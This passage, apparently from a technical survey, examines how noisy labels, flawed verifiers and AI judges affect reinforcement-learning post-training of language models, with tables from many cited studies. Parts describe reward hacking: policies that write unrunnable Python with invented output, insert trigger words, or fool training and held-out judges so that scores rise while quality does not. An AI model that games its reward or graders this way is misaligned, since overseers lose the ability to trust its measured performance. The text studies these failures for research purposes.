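| Mid-training | Mid-training | +13.7 points | 14.5% → 39.3% |

The mid-training checkpoint gained more from both sets, but the differences in gain did not pass the statistical tests that the researchers had planned in advance. Of the six tests, only one passed after correction for multiple comparisons, and it measured how far scores moved in either direction. The alternative rule also reverses which checkpoint starts out ahead. Under that rule, the pre-training checkpoint got much worse when trained on random rewards. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the two checkpoints responded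 differently to the same signal, but it does not show how much arithmetic either could do beforehand.

The prompt also affected the result. Mao and colleagues took a checkpoint from the end of mid-training, replaced the questions with random tokens and again gave random rewards. In one version they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, and in the other they made the whole prompt random. Accuracy on real problems started at 20.5%. It reached 68.5% in the best of 32 runs with the instruction, but no run without it ended above 23%. Neither the questions nor the rewards contained any mathematics, so the gain must have come largely from the model, with the instruction as a cue.

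The 68.5% score is easy to misread because it comes from only one run. The average with the instruction was 17.5%, below the starting score. Four of the 32 runs gained more than 10 points, and eight fell to 5% or less. With random prompts throughout, the average hardly changed. The difference in the number of successful runs could be due to chance (p = 0.125), but the difference in how much the scores moved, up or down, could not plausibly be. The instruction made the effects of training on noise larger, and those effects were more often harmful than helpful.

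Choosing the best run also reintroduces information about correctness, which random rewards were meant to exclude, because researchers need the correct answers to tell which run is best. Mao and colleagues show that picking one run from N can convey at most log₂ N bits about correctness, which is 3 bits for eight runs and 5 for 32. Five bits are far too few to specify how to do arithmetic, so the best run still supports the claim that the ability came mostly from the model. But they are enough to pick out a rare success among many failures. Reachability is defined by expected score, which random rewards with the instruction lowered by 3 points. A checkpoint can improve without feedback on correctness, as the best runs did, but it usually did not.

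### Why a correct reward can fail

The dormant checkpoints gained almost nothing from correct rewards because they almost never produced a right answer for the reward to reinforce.

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for producing a particular film quotation, using a reward that was perfectly accurate in every case. Qwen2-7B produced the quotation about 3.5% of the time at the start and learned it after roughly 40 steps without progress. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B produced it about 0.5% of the time and never learned it. At those rates, a group of eight attempts would include at least one success about 25% of the time for the larger model and 4% for the smaller. The two models differ in more than their starting rates, so the researchers also changed the rate within a model by training it beforehand. Versions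 trained to produce the quotation then learned quickly, while versions trained to avoid it failed completely.

A model that has each of the skills a task requires may still fail to improve under reinforcement learning. Qu trained three small language models on tasks that combine simple operations. Some checkpoints performed every operation reliably but did not improve, because they never produced a complete solution for the reward to reinforce. After a modest amount of training on worked examples that combined the operations, the models could produce complete solutions, and reinforcement learning then led to large gains.

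Clay and colleagues found that a more detailed reward can teach a behaviour that the base model almost never shows. For the quotation, they gave partial credit based on how many characters of a response would have to change to match it. For a competition problem, an AI judge gave partial credit for each of five components of a known solution. Both rewards contain far more of the answer than a final verdict does. Measuring the distance to a quotation requires having the quotation, and partial credit towards a different one would have taught the model that one instead. When a model with almost no initial chance of success learns the target this way, the improvement is much better evidence that the signal contained the right information.

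## Label noise and verifier error: which mistakes training hides

A verifier with an answer key still makes mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 responses that rule-based checkers had rejected. It found that 38.5% were correct and had been rejected mostly because of differences in language, formatting or notation. They also cite a study of software repair in which an automated attacker searched for wrong patches that passed the unit tests and found one for 28.5% of the tasks. Training on such verifiers can still improve a model. How much the improvement reveals about the mistakes depends on whether they are random or follow a pattern the model can learn.

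### Random errors shrink the signal

Suppose that a verifier accepts a fixed fraction of wrong answers, FP, and rejects a fixed fraction of correct ones, FN, whatever the answers look like. Let c be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer then earns FP on average and a correct one earns 1 − FN. One formula covers both cases:

expected reward = FP + (1 − FP − FN) × c = FP + J × c

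J, which statisticians call Youden's index, is one minus the sum of the verifier's false positive and false negative rates. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward. Every expected reward includes the same false positive rate, so the subtraction cancels it and leaves J times the signal from a perfect verifier.

For example, a verifier with 10% false positives and 20% false negatives has a J of 0.7. If 40% of responses are correct, the average rewards are as follows.

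| | Perfect verifier | Verifier with J = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Wrong answer | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| All answers | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Correct answer, relative to the mean | +0.60 | +0.42 |
| Wrong answer, relative to the mean | −0.40 | −0.28 |

The values in the last two rows shrink to 70% and keep their signs. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, but here that is about 0.49 for both verifiers. The faulty verifier mislabels 14% of the responses and still pushes the policy in the right direction.

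The covariance between reward and correctness is J × (share correct) × (share wrong), so it stays positive throughout training if J does. In the earlier example with three kinds of answer, the covariance turned negative because the overseer preferred one kind of wrong answer and training made that kind more common. Random errors favour no particular kind of wrong answer, so they don't push the policy towards one.

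### The predicted switch at J = 0

Rad and colleagues worked out what this means for a whole training run. In their simplest model, p is the share of wrong answers to a question, and

rate of change of p = −η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except J and the minus sign is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is positive, wrong answers gradually disappear. If J is zero, their share stays the same on average, and if J is negative, they take over. As long as J is positive, noise affects only how long training takes. A verifier with a J of 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as a perfect one.

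The prediction about the final result assumes that training has no penalty for drifting from the base model. With a penalty, training settles where the penalty balances the reward. A lower J leaves more wrong answers at that point, no matter how long training continues.

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems. They treated the unit tests' verdicts as correct and randomly flipped some of them. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on its first attempt. The table shows averages over five runs.

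| J | False positives | False negatives | Accuracy after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% | −12.6 |

The switch occurred about where the theory predicts. The model improved slightly even when trained with a verifier that accepted 70% of wrong programs. Training stopped after two passes through the problems, when the noisy runs were still behind, so the experiment did not confirm that noise leaves the final result unchanged. Rad and colleagues leave open whether those runs would have caught up.

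With J at 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Dividing by σ, the standard deviation of the rewards, may explain this. When most answers are wrong, a verifier whose only errors are false negatives gives nearly every answer a 0, so σ is small and dividing by it enlarges the update. According to the formula, the update at the model's starting accuracy is more than twice as large with false negatives as with false positives, but late in training, when most answers are correct, it is larger with false positives.

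### How much random noise models tolerate

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and flipped the rewards for randomly chosen questions, so that wrong responses to those questions earned 1 and correct ones earned 0. With 40% of the questions flipped, J (the rate at which correct responses were rewarded minus the rate at which wrong ones were) was only 0.2, yet the model's best accuracy on MATH500 was 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without flips. Training failed only at 50%, where J is zero.

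Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, report a similar tolerance for noise in Qwen3-8B trained on short Python problems. Without noise, the trained model's programs passed 89.0% of the unit tests on average. Flipping the rewards for 20% of the groups lowered this by less than 1 point, and flipping 30% lowered it by about 2. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty; at 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. On graduate-level science questions, the same model's score rose from 54.0% to 60.0% with correct rewards and to 60.3% with rewards flipped for 30% of the groups, in one run each.

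An overseer that is wrong a third of the time at random has a J of about 0.33, higher than in the run with 40% flips, so Qwen2.5-7B would probably finish within four points of its accuracy under a perfect overseer. A researcher with only the faulty overseer would see accuracy climb from 5% to more than 70% and have no clean run for comparison. Since improvement is almost certain with either overseer, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the rise hardly helps to tell them apart. The speed of the rise doesn't help much either, because it also depends on the learning rate, the model and the questions.

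Lv and colleagues also trained policies to answer open-ended questions, using reward models that were 85%, 75% or 65% accurate on held-out human judgements. GPT-4o then compared the policies' answers. The policy trained with the 85% model won only 4 percentage points more comparisons than it lost against the policy trained with the 75% model, but 25 points more against the one trained with the 65% model. The reward model's accuracy can therefore matter a good deal to the final policy. But the 65% model also gave less varied scores, which may have slowed training, so its errors may not explain the whole difference.

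The results on mathematics make noise look more harmless than it is. Lv and colleagues' model started at about 5% on MATH500, while Shao and colleagues measured 41.6% for the same base model under different test conditions. Much of the rise may therefore come from format or from abilities the model already had. In another run, Lv and colleagues ignored correctness and rewarded 40 phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "we know that". Accuracy peaked at 70.21% before the responses grew too long to finish. Training with correct rewards scored 5.6 points higher than that, and training with 40% of the rewards flipped scored only 1.8 points higher. By this measure, the noise removed about two thirds of the benefit of checking answers.

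Tolerance for label noise also depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in Lv and colleagues' experiments when rewards were flipped for 30% of the questions. J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, was still 0.4, so the theory predicts only slower learning. Lv and colleagues attribute the collapse to the model's weaker reasoning.

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) tested the error rates from the worked example, 10% false positives and 20% false negatives. Llama-3.2-3B reached 51.0% on the MATH benchmark, compared with 52.8% without noise. With error rates of 30% and 40% it reached 52.6%, so differences of this size are probably mostly luck. Gupta and Joshi report that other models in the same work lost up to 30.7 points, and they think the training setup, which did not use clipping, may account for part of the loss.

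Two verifiers with the same error rate can also have different effects. Plesner and colleagues found that flipping individual responses did more harm than flipping whole groups, although Lv and colleagues had expected individual flips to do little harm. At a rate of 10%, individual flips lowered the best score from 90.0% to 86.4%, though this figure comes from only two runs. Group flips lowered it to 89.1%. Flipping a whole group exactly reverses its advantages, so if this happens with probability q, the average advantage is (1 − 2q) times the correct one. Flipping one response also changes the advantages of the others in its group, because GRPO calculates them using the group's mean and standard deviation.

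### Wrong labels, checked again

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked by hand 20 of the labels that *Spurious Rewards* had treated as incorrect, and found that eight were correct. Some questions had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the checking program had not recognised two forms of the same answer as equal. Training on the supposedly incorrect labels had raised MATH500 accuracy almost as much as training on the answer key, which had seemed to show that models could tolerate even a training set with no correct labels.

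They then checked the whole dataset. GPT-5 Pro listed all the valid answers to each question, a program compared the labels with these lists, and GPT-5 looked for matches the program had missed. Zhu and Kang checked samples of GPT-5's verdicts by hand and revised its instructions when they found errors. The last sample of 100 contained none, which puts the error rate below about 3% with 95% confidence. They removed the 16.4% of labels found to be correct, which left 12,769 questions with wrong labels. They describe 16% as a minimum, and the first hand check suggests the true share of correct labels could be higher.

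Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining wrong labels gave lower accuracy than training on clean ones, by 9.0 points on MATH500, 10.0 points on AIME and 8.5 points on the AMC, an easier contest. The wrong labels did no better than a format reward and were up to 5.6 points worse on some tests. Zhu and Kang also tried random integers as labels, which left the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below the base model. This result is compatible with the gains from coin-flip rewards, because a coin flip rewards correct and wrong responses equally often, while a random integer seldom matches any response and usually rewards a wrong one when it does.

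The model trained on wrong labels scored higher than the base model on pass@1 but up to 6.1 points lower on pass@k at larger k. The model trained on clean labels scored above the others at every k. A researcher who measured only pass@1 would have seen a small improvement and missed that the model trained on wrong labels solved fewer problems than the base model when given several attempts.

The training reward was even more misleading, averaging 149% higher with the wrong labels than with clean ones. The wrong labels came from the base model's most common wrong answers, so the model could easily produce them.

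Zhu and Kang's results undermine the earlier evidence that a model can learn reasoning from wrong labels. With the correct labels removed, the model trained on wrong labels scored 9.0 points below the model trained on the answer key on MATH500, instead of 5.0 points below. It also lost its 10.3-point lead over the model trained with the format reward.

Zhu and Kang attribute the earlier result mainly to the correct labels in the dataset, but judging by their figures, these seem to be only part of the explanation. Wrong labels lowered the average score on five tests by 1.5 points when they made up 10% of the data and by 9.8 points when they made up all of it. If the drop grows fairly steadily between 10% and 100%, making 16% of the labels correct would recover only about 1.5 points. The experiments also used different settings, which may explain some of the remaining difference.

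Changing the algorithm did not make up for wrong labels. With half the labels wrong, five newer training methods did about as well as plain GRPO and scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained on clean labels. One of the five corrects for random label errors, and it also fell short even though Zhu and Kang gave it the true error rates.

Zhu and Kang found similar harm from human mistakes in BIRD, a dataset for training models to turn questions into database queries. They checked 600 randomly chosen examples and found errors in 372 (62%). They then trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the original examples and on the corrected ones. Accuracy was 5.7 to 12.1 points lower with the original examples. They measured this on a corrected version of the test, since the standard version had errors in 32% of its examples. On the standard version, a model could have gained points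 by learning to make the same kinds of mistakes as the annotators.

### Why wrong labels can still produce a rise

The formula for J treats all wrong answers alike, but a wrong label rewards only one of them. The formula implies that training only on wrong labels should have made the model steadily worse, because J is negative when some wrong answers earn a reward and correct answers never do.

Training on wrong labels teaches a model to finish its response and box an answer, as a format reward does. This habit carries over to other questions, where the wrong answers themselves are no help. That would explain why the wrong labels did about as well as the format reward.

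When only some labels are wrong, the correct ones can also make up for them. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes labels that the model sometimes produces from labels it never produces. A wrong label has no effect on training if no response matches it, but if some responses do, training makes that wrong answer more likely. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, which scored 52.6% on MATH500 before training, on 800 mathematics problems with different shares of wrong labels.

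| Share of wrong labels | MATH500, wrong labels the model never produces | MATH500, wrong labels the model produces |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83.6% | 77.8% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 73.6% |
| 50% | 76.0% | 74.6% |
| 70% | 76.4% | 74.2% |
| 90% | 73.4% | 43.0% |

Raising the share of wrong labels from 30% to 70% made almost no difference to MATH500 accuracy, so a researcher could not have told from a 22-point gain whether most of the labels were right or wrong. Other tests were more sensitive. On ARC, a set of school science questions, accuracy fell from 80.8% to 66.2% over the same range when the wrong labels were ones the model could produce, which was still far above the 35.8% it scored before training.

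Yang and colleagues also tracked the model's most common answer to each training question when half the labels were wrong. Early in training, these answers became more accurate at a similar rate for correctly and incorrectly labelled questions, and the two groups separated only later. The researchers attribute the early similarity to updates from correctly labelled questions, which also improve the model's answers to the mislabelled ones. A short training run might therefore end before the wrong labels have any visible effect.

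### Errors that a model can exploit

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random errors with errors that depend on what a response contains. They trained models to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and built specific flaws into an otherwise perfect verifier. One version accepted every response containing the word "python". The table shows accuracy on 500 new problems.

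| Flaw in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of the wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of the correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response with "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response with "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

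Before training, the models scored 20.6% and 16.2% when sampled at the temperature used in training. (At a lower temperature, the untrained Qwen model already reached 53.3%.)

With the "python" flaw, the models wrote Python code that they could not run, followed it with an invented output, and earned a reward every time. With the "Certainly" flaw, they put the word at the start of mostly sound reasoning. They still improved, but once nearly every response earned a reward, they had little left to learn from.

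The harm from a given flaw also depends on the model. When Shao and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B for writing "python", it became more accurate, because it already reasoned well in code.

Egashira and colleagues describe this dependence with *conditional advantage*. They compute each response's advantage using a perfect verifier and average the advantages of the responses that contain the trigger. This average is positive if those responses are correct more often than the others. They trained models with many three-word phrases as triggers and give four as examples.

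| Trigger phrase | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | Accuracy at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The phrase "reason step by" was common and was correlated with worse answers, and training that rewarded it produced a model that repeated its instructions over and over. "Let me verify" was also correlated with worse answers, but it was rarer, and the model learned to solve the problems without it. Its final accuracy was about the same as with a perfect verifier, so the training curve did not show that the verifier would accept any wrong answer containing "let me verify". Anyone who later used that verifier to grade a model that often used the phrase would get badly wrong results.

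The "python" flaw could be just as invisible. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, never wrote the word during training, and its curve looked like the curve from a perfect verifier. The flaw also did little harm when the verifier accepted only half of the wrong answers containing "python". A good curve is therefore some evidence that the verifier has no flaw that this model could easily trigger and that would have ruined its answers. It gives much less evidence about flaws that the model never triggered or that did not stop it from improving.

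A verifier's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how much it harmed training. Verifiers that accepted answers that were too high or too low by a certain amount did less damage than those that accepted errors in only one direction, even though the one-sided verifiers made fewer mistakes. Egashira and colleagues suggest that a one-sided error steadily pushes the model towards overestimates or underestimates. A verifier that rejected every answer in English initially rejected nearly all correct answers, but this mainly delayed training. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo got past the language detector by inserting repetitive English words.

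J can also change during training. When the verifier accepted approximate answers, its false positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. It was then accepting almost every answer, right or wrong, so J was close to zero, yet the models ended up far more accurate than they started. Their improvement therefore did not show that the verifier was reliable.

Occasional use of a perfect verifier can hide the problem further. For flaws that had limited improvement without causing a collapse, using one on every tenth step was mostly enough to bring accuracy close to normal. In most cases, the models kept producing the trigger alongside correct reasoning, and the flawed verifier still accepted everything. For "python", Egashira and colleagues had to use the perfect verifier on every second step to prevent a collapse.

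### "Good enough" and "destructive"

The experiments by Plesner and colleagues and by Zhu and Kang concern different errors, so the papers need not conflict, even though their titles seem to. Plesner and colleagues flipped rewards at random, with new flips each time a question came up, so the mistakes tended to cancel out. They note that this does not represent a verifier that consistently misjudges certain answers. In Zhu and Kang's experiments, the wrong labels stayed wrong throughout training and matched mistakes the model already tended to make.

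Gupta and Joshi resolve most of the apparent conflicts among their 58 studies by concluding that the harm from verifier errors depends less on how often they occur than on whether the policy can find and repeat the ones that earn a reward. Random errors mostly slow learning, though they can also lower final accuracy if training is short or penalizes drift. False positives that the policy can trigger stall progress or cause collapse.

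They place a third group between these, made up of errors tied to particular questions or tests that the policy cannot turn into a general strategy. In one study they cite, faulty unit tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points, while accuracy on held-out problems changed by only 0.20. They also put Zhu and Kang's labels in this group, which seems right for new questions, since a wrong answer to one question earns no reward on the next. But the model clearly exploited the labels on the training questions, as its high rewards there show.

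This account explains the direction of most results better than their size. It does not explain why Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at a noise level that Qwen2.5-7B tolerated, and Gupta and Joshi found no theory for exploitable errors comparable to the one for random errors. The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most tasks were mathematical. Several of the main results each come from a single run. Egashira and colleagues knew which flaws they had built in and could measure the damage with a perfect verifier. Real verifiers may have several flaws at once, and on tasks without an answer key, researchers have no perfect verifier to find them with.

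## AI feedback and gains measured by the judge that trained the model

On tasks without an answer key, researchers often use one language model to provide the training signal and then ask a language model to measure the result. If both are the same model, a mistake in the signal can also appear in the measurement. Suppose a judge's score is the true quality of an answer plus a bonus for length. Then

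measured gain = change in quality + change in length bonus

and the judge's scores cannot separate the two. A policy that had only learned to write longer answers would also show a gain. Premise 1 of the argument from improvement, that the model answers better, therefore needs support from some other measurement.

### What GPT-4's feedback added

Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, examined the form of RLAIF that developers of open models commonly used at the time. It has five steps:

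1. A *teacher* model writes answers to some of the training prompts (10% of them in these experiments), and the base model learns to imitate them.
2. For each remaining prompt, the researchers pair an answer from the teacher with one from the newly trained model.
3. A *critic* model picks the better answer in each pair.
4. The model trains on these choices.
5. An *evaluator* model compares the trained model's answers to 805 test instructions with those of an older model, a version of GPT-3. The share of comparisons it wins is its score.

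Step 4 used direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. For each pair of answers it minimizes

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(preferred) / π₀(preferred)) − log(π(other) / π₀(other))])

where π is an answer's probability under the model in training, π₀ is its probability when step 4 began, σ is the logistic function and β controls how far the model can drift. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the other one. As with GRPO, nothing in the formula depends on whether the critic chose correctly.

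Popular training sets of the time contained demonstrations from GPT-3.5, while the feedback came from the stronger GPT-4. In this setup, GPT-4's feedback clearly improved most of the base models that Sharma and colleagues tested, in some cases by more than 10 percentage points, and Claude's feedback had a similar effect. But when the researchers left out the feedback and trained the base models to imitate GPT-4's own answers to all the prompts, every model did at least as well as it had with GPT-3.5 demonstrations followed by feedback. When GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and gave the feedback, the feedback added little or nothing to imitation alone.

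Sharma and colleagues conclude that the feedback had mostly made up for a weak teacher model. The same gain was available without using GPT-4 as a judge, though someone who saw only the original gain might have credited it to GPT-4's skill at judging.

This could happen even if GPT-4's judgements were right. Sharma and colleagues simulate a case with 100 possible answers, in which the preference labels come from the true reward. The teacher's answers rank around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Imitating the teacher still works better than training on the preferences, because the student rarely produces a very good answer for the preferences to reinforce.

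The choice of base model also affected the win rate more than the source of the answers that the critic compared. Mistral 7B reached 71.1% when it trained on pairs that included its own answers and 68.5% on pairs that included Llama 7B's. Llama 7B reached 45.0% with its own answers and 47.6% with Mistral's.

In all these experiments, the critic was also the evaluator and used the same prompt in both roles. Sharma and colleagues did this to keep the preferences in training and testing as similar as possible, and to reduce concerns about over-optimization, in which a policy keeps gaining on a proxy while losing on the real measure. This gave RLAIF the best chance of doing well, which makes its failure to beat imitation more surprising. But with one judge in both roles, the proxy and the measure are nearly the same thing, so nobody could tell from the scores whether a policy had learned to exploit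 that judge. GPT-4 may also give higher scores to answers that resemble its own, which would help the models that imitated it.

### Gains that people confirmed

Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by having people compare the final policies. People preferred the policy trained on AI feedback to the starting policy 71% of the time in summarization and 63% of the time in helpful dialogue. The figures for policies trained on human feedback were 73% and 64%, not significantly different from those for AI feedback. In a third task, people rated 88% of the AI-feedback policy's responses as harmless, compared with 76% for the human-feedback policy and 64% for the starting policy.

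These are real improvements by a measure the AI labeler did not control, but they are much weaker evidence that the labeler was right. In the main summarization experiment, the labeler was a large model that agreed with human preferences on 78.0% of pairs. Lee and colleagues then replaced it with a labeler no larger than the policy. The smaller labeler agreed with human preferences on only 62.7% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. People still preferred the resulting policy to the starting one 68% of the time.

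If the labelers' errors were random, they would multiply the preference signal by 2 × agreement − 1, much as a noisy verifier's errors multiply its signal by J. The factor is 0.56 for the large labeler and 0.25 for the small one, so on this assumption the small labeler produced nearly the same result with less than half the signal. Some of the disagreement reflects taste, since people agree with each other on only 73 to 77% of such pairs. Accuracy still matters, though. When Lee and colleagues trained two policies on labels that differed in how well they matched human preferences, the better labels produced a significantly better policy.

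In the dialogue task, Lee and colleagues also had a model score the answers of a policy that started from the same checkpoint as that model. People preferred the trained policy 66% of the time. Sharma and colleagues' explanation cannot account for this gain, because there was no stronger model whose answers the policy could imitate.

Human raters can also share a bias with an AI judge. The trained policies wrote longer responses than the starting policy, and raters may prefer longer responses regardless of quality. After a correction for length, the trained policies still outperformed the starting policy in summarization and dialogue. On another dataset, neither human nor AI feedback produced a meaningful improvement after that correction.

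### Judging can be easier than writing

A model that trains on its own judgements may improve because it can recognise a good answer more reliably than it can write one. Motwani and colleagues formalise this idea by comparing G, the average quality of a single answer from a model, with V(N), the average quality of the answer that the same model picks as the best of N. The model has a *generation–verification gap* if V(N) is greater than G for some N.

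With two answers, this gap determines whether training on the model's choices will help at first. Let Q be an answer's quality, and let R be the probability that the judge prefers it to another random answer to the same prompt. Every comparison has one winner, so R averages one half. Either answer can be the winner, so the winner's average quality is 2E[QR], and

V(2) − G = 2E[QR] − E[Q] = 2 × Cov(Q, R)

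Under the reweighting formula for training, quality rises at a rate equal to Cov(Q, R). If a model can pick the better of two of its own answers more often than not, in the average sense that Cov(Q, R) is positive, it will improve by training a little on its own choices, even without a stronger teacher. This is the best argument for inferring something about a judge from improvement.

Motwani and colleagues found such a gap in fiction writing. Each of two Qwen3 models wrote N stories per prompt, compared them in pairs and picked the one with the most wins. GPT-5.2 then judged the picks against ordinary stories. The picks won more than half the time from N = 2 onwards, and their advantage grew with N and was larger for the larger model. The researchers then trained the 4-billion-parameter model with a frozen copy of itself as the judge, and people preferred the trained model's stories to the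 original's 70.5% of the time.

But a judge can produce a large gap and still be badly wrong. In the earlier example with three kinds of answer (30% correct, 69% plainly wrong and 1% persuasive but wrong), the overseer ranks the persuasive wrong answers highest. It picks a correct answer only if at least one of the N answers is correct and none is persuasive but wrong, so V(N) = 0.99ᴺ − 0.69ᴺ.

| Number of answers (N) | Chance that the overseer picks a correct one |
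|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.37 |
| 200 | 0.13 |

A researcher who tried up to eight answers would find that the judge's choice is much better than a random answer, and that the gap grows with the number of answers, N. But from N = 120 onwards, the judge's choice is worse than a random answer. A positive gap shows that the judge is informative about the answers in the sample, not that it is right about rarer answers, which training may make common.

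Training on a fixed set of criteria had not consistently raised the win rate, so Motwani and colleagues added a new criterion every 100 steps and gave it half the weight. This gave the policy less time to exploit any one criterion. The model then kept improving for more than 1,000 steps. Changing the criteria would probably have been unnecessary if the judge had been right about every story the policy might write.

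The gap between how well a model checks answers and how well it produces them should be widest where checking is almost mechanical. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained small models on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The models graded their own solutions. Their grades became less accurate at around step 200, as the policy began to exploit them, but accuracy later recovered and settled above 50%. The share of correct solutions rose throughout, so a researcher tracking only the model's performance would not have noticed that its judge had become less accurate.

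### Majority votes as labels

A model can also supply its own training signal without judging anything, by taking its majority vote on each question as the label. He and colleagues worked out what happens next. If the most common answer has probability p, training fully against this reward changes it, by the reweighting formula, to

new p = p × e^η / (p × e^η + 1 − p)

With η = 1, an answer that the model gives 40% of the time would rise to 64%, then 83%, then 93% in successive rounds. Real updates move only part of this distance each round. The paper proves that if the most common answer stays the same and each update makes it more probable, the policy ends up always giving that answer, right or wrong.

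Training a model to give its own most common answers can raise its accuracy considerably, even when many of the answers used as labels are wrong. Suppose that on 60 of 100 questions, a model's most common answer is correct, and it gives that answer half the time. On the other 40, its most common answer is wrong, and it gives the correct one a fifth of the time. Its average accuracy is 38%. If training makes the model always give its most common answer, accuracy rises to 60%, although 40% of the labels were wrong and the model can no longer solve any of those 40 questions.

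The rewards can also be much more accurate than the labels. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which 37% of the majority labels were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were. When a model's answers are widely scattered, few responses match a wrong label. Most of the responses that don't match it are wrong too, so giving them no reward is correct. As training makes the model give the wrong label's answer more often, more wrong responses earn a reward.

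He and colleagues observed this decline when they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, majority voting matched or beat an answer key on three contest benchmarks. Later, the reward kept rising while the reward's accuracy and the model's test scores fell. Gupta and Joshi report that in one of these runs, the share of rewards that agreed with an answer key dropped from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps, which is no better than chance. Even with the most stable settings He and colleagues found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

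A collapse alone does not prove that the signal was wrong. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026) describes a run that trained a Qwen model on programming tasks with rewards from an automatic code grader instead of the model's own votes. The model's pass@1 rose from 25% to 81% in 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that wrong labels caused the decline under majority voting in *When Self-Belief Misleads*. They trained three Qwen3 models on labels chosen by majority vote from each model's own answers. All three improved, then deteriorated rapidly after the labels had begun to get less accurate. When the researchers used an answer key to remove the wrong labels, performance became stable.

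He and colleagues found that the model could stay stable when trained on a small set of problems, even if the labels were wrong. Training on 32 or 128 problems did not cause a collapse within 600 steps, while training on 512 or more did. In the most extreme test, they chose 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was nearly always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the labels matched the answer key, yet the model's accuracy on two contest benchmarks improved. They think that training on so few problems changes the model only locally, and that becoming more decisive can then help on other questions where its preferred answer happens to be right.

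Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked individual problems while three models trained on majority votes. Over the whole set, 21.6% of problems degraded and only 0.7% were newly learned, while pass@1 reportedly stayed flat or rose. A problem counted as degraded if the model at first solved it at least half the time and its success rate later fell by more than 20 points. A newly learned problem went from a success rate below 15% to at least 50%. Gupta and Joshi call the degraded problems "lost", but some remained partly solvable.

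These figures are hard to reconcile. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy fell by an average of 57 points on 13.8% of problems. That alone would lower its overall accuracy by about 8 points, and no other group of problems improved enough to make up for it. Yet Lin and colleagues report that pass@1 rose from 77.2% to 81.0%. The higher figure may come from an earlier checkpoint, before most of the damage. Majority voting can raise average accuracy while making some problems unsolvable, as in the example with 100 questions, but the size of the hidden loss in these experiments is uncertain.

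### A second judge

Measuring the result with a model other than the training judge seems an obvious improvement. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) used one set of judges for training and a stronger, held-out "gold-standard" judge for evaluation. According to Gupta and Joshi, policies learned to exploit training judges that gave verdicts without reasoning first, regardless of the judges' size. Policies trained with judges that reasoned first did much better with the gold-standard judge, which looked like success.

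The policies had found ways to fool that judge too. A policy trained from Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model, discovered patterns that misled the much stronger gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, and it won 89.6% of its comparisons in the creative-writing part of a public benchmark. The reasoning judges worked well only if they had learned from examples of the gold-standard judge's reasoning. They may therefore have inherited some of its weaknesses, so that a policy that exploited one judge would also exploit the other, even though the gold-standard judge was not used to score the policy during training.

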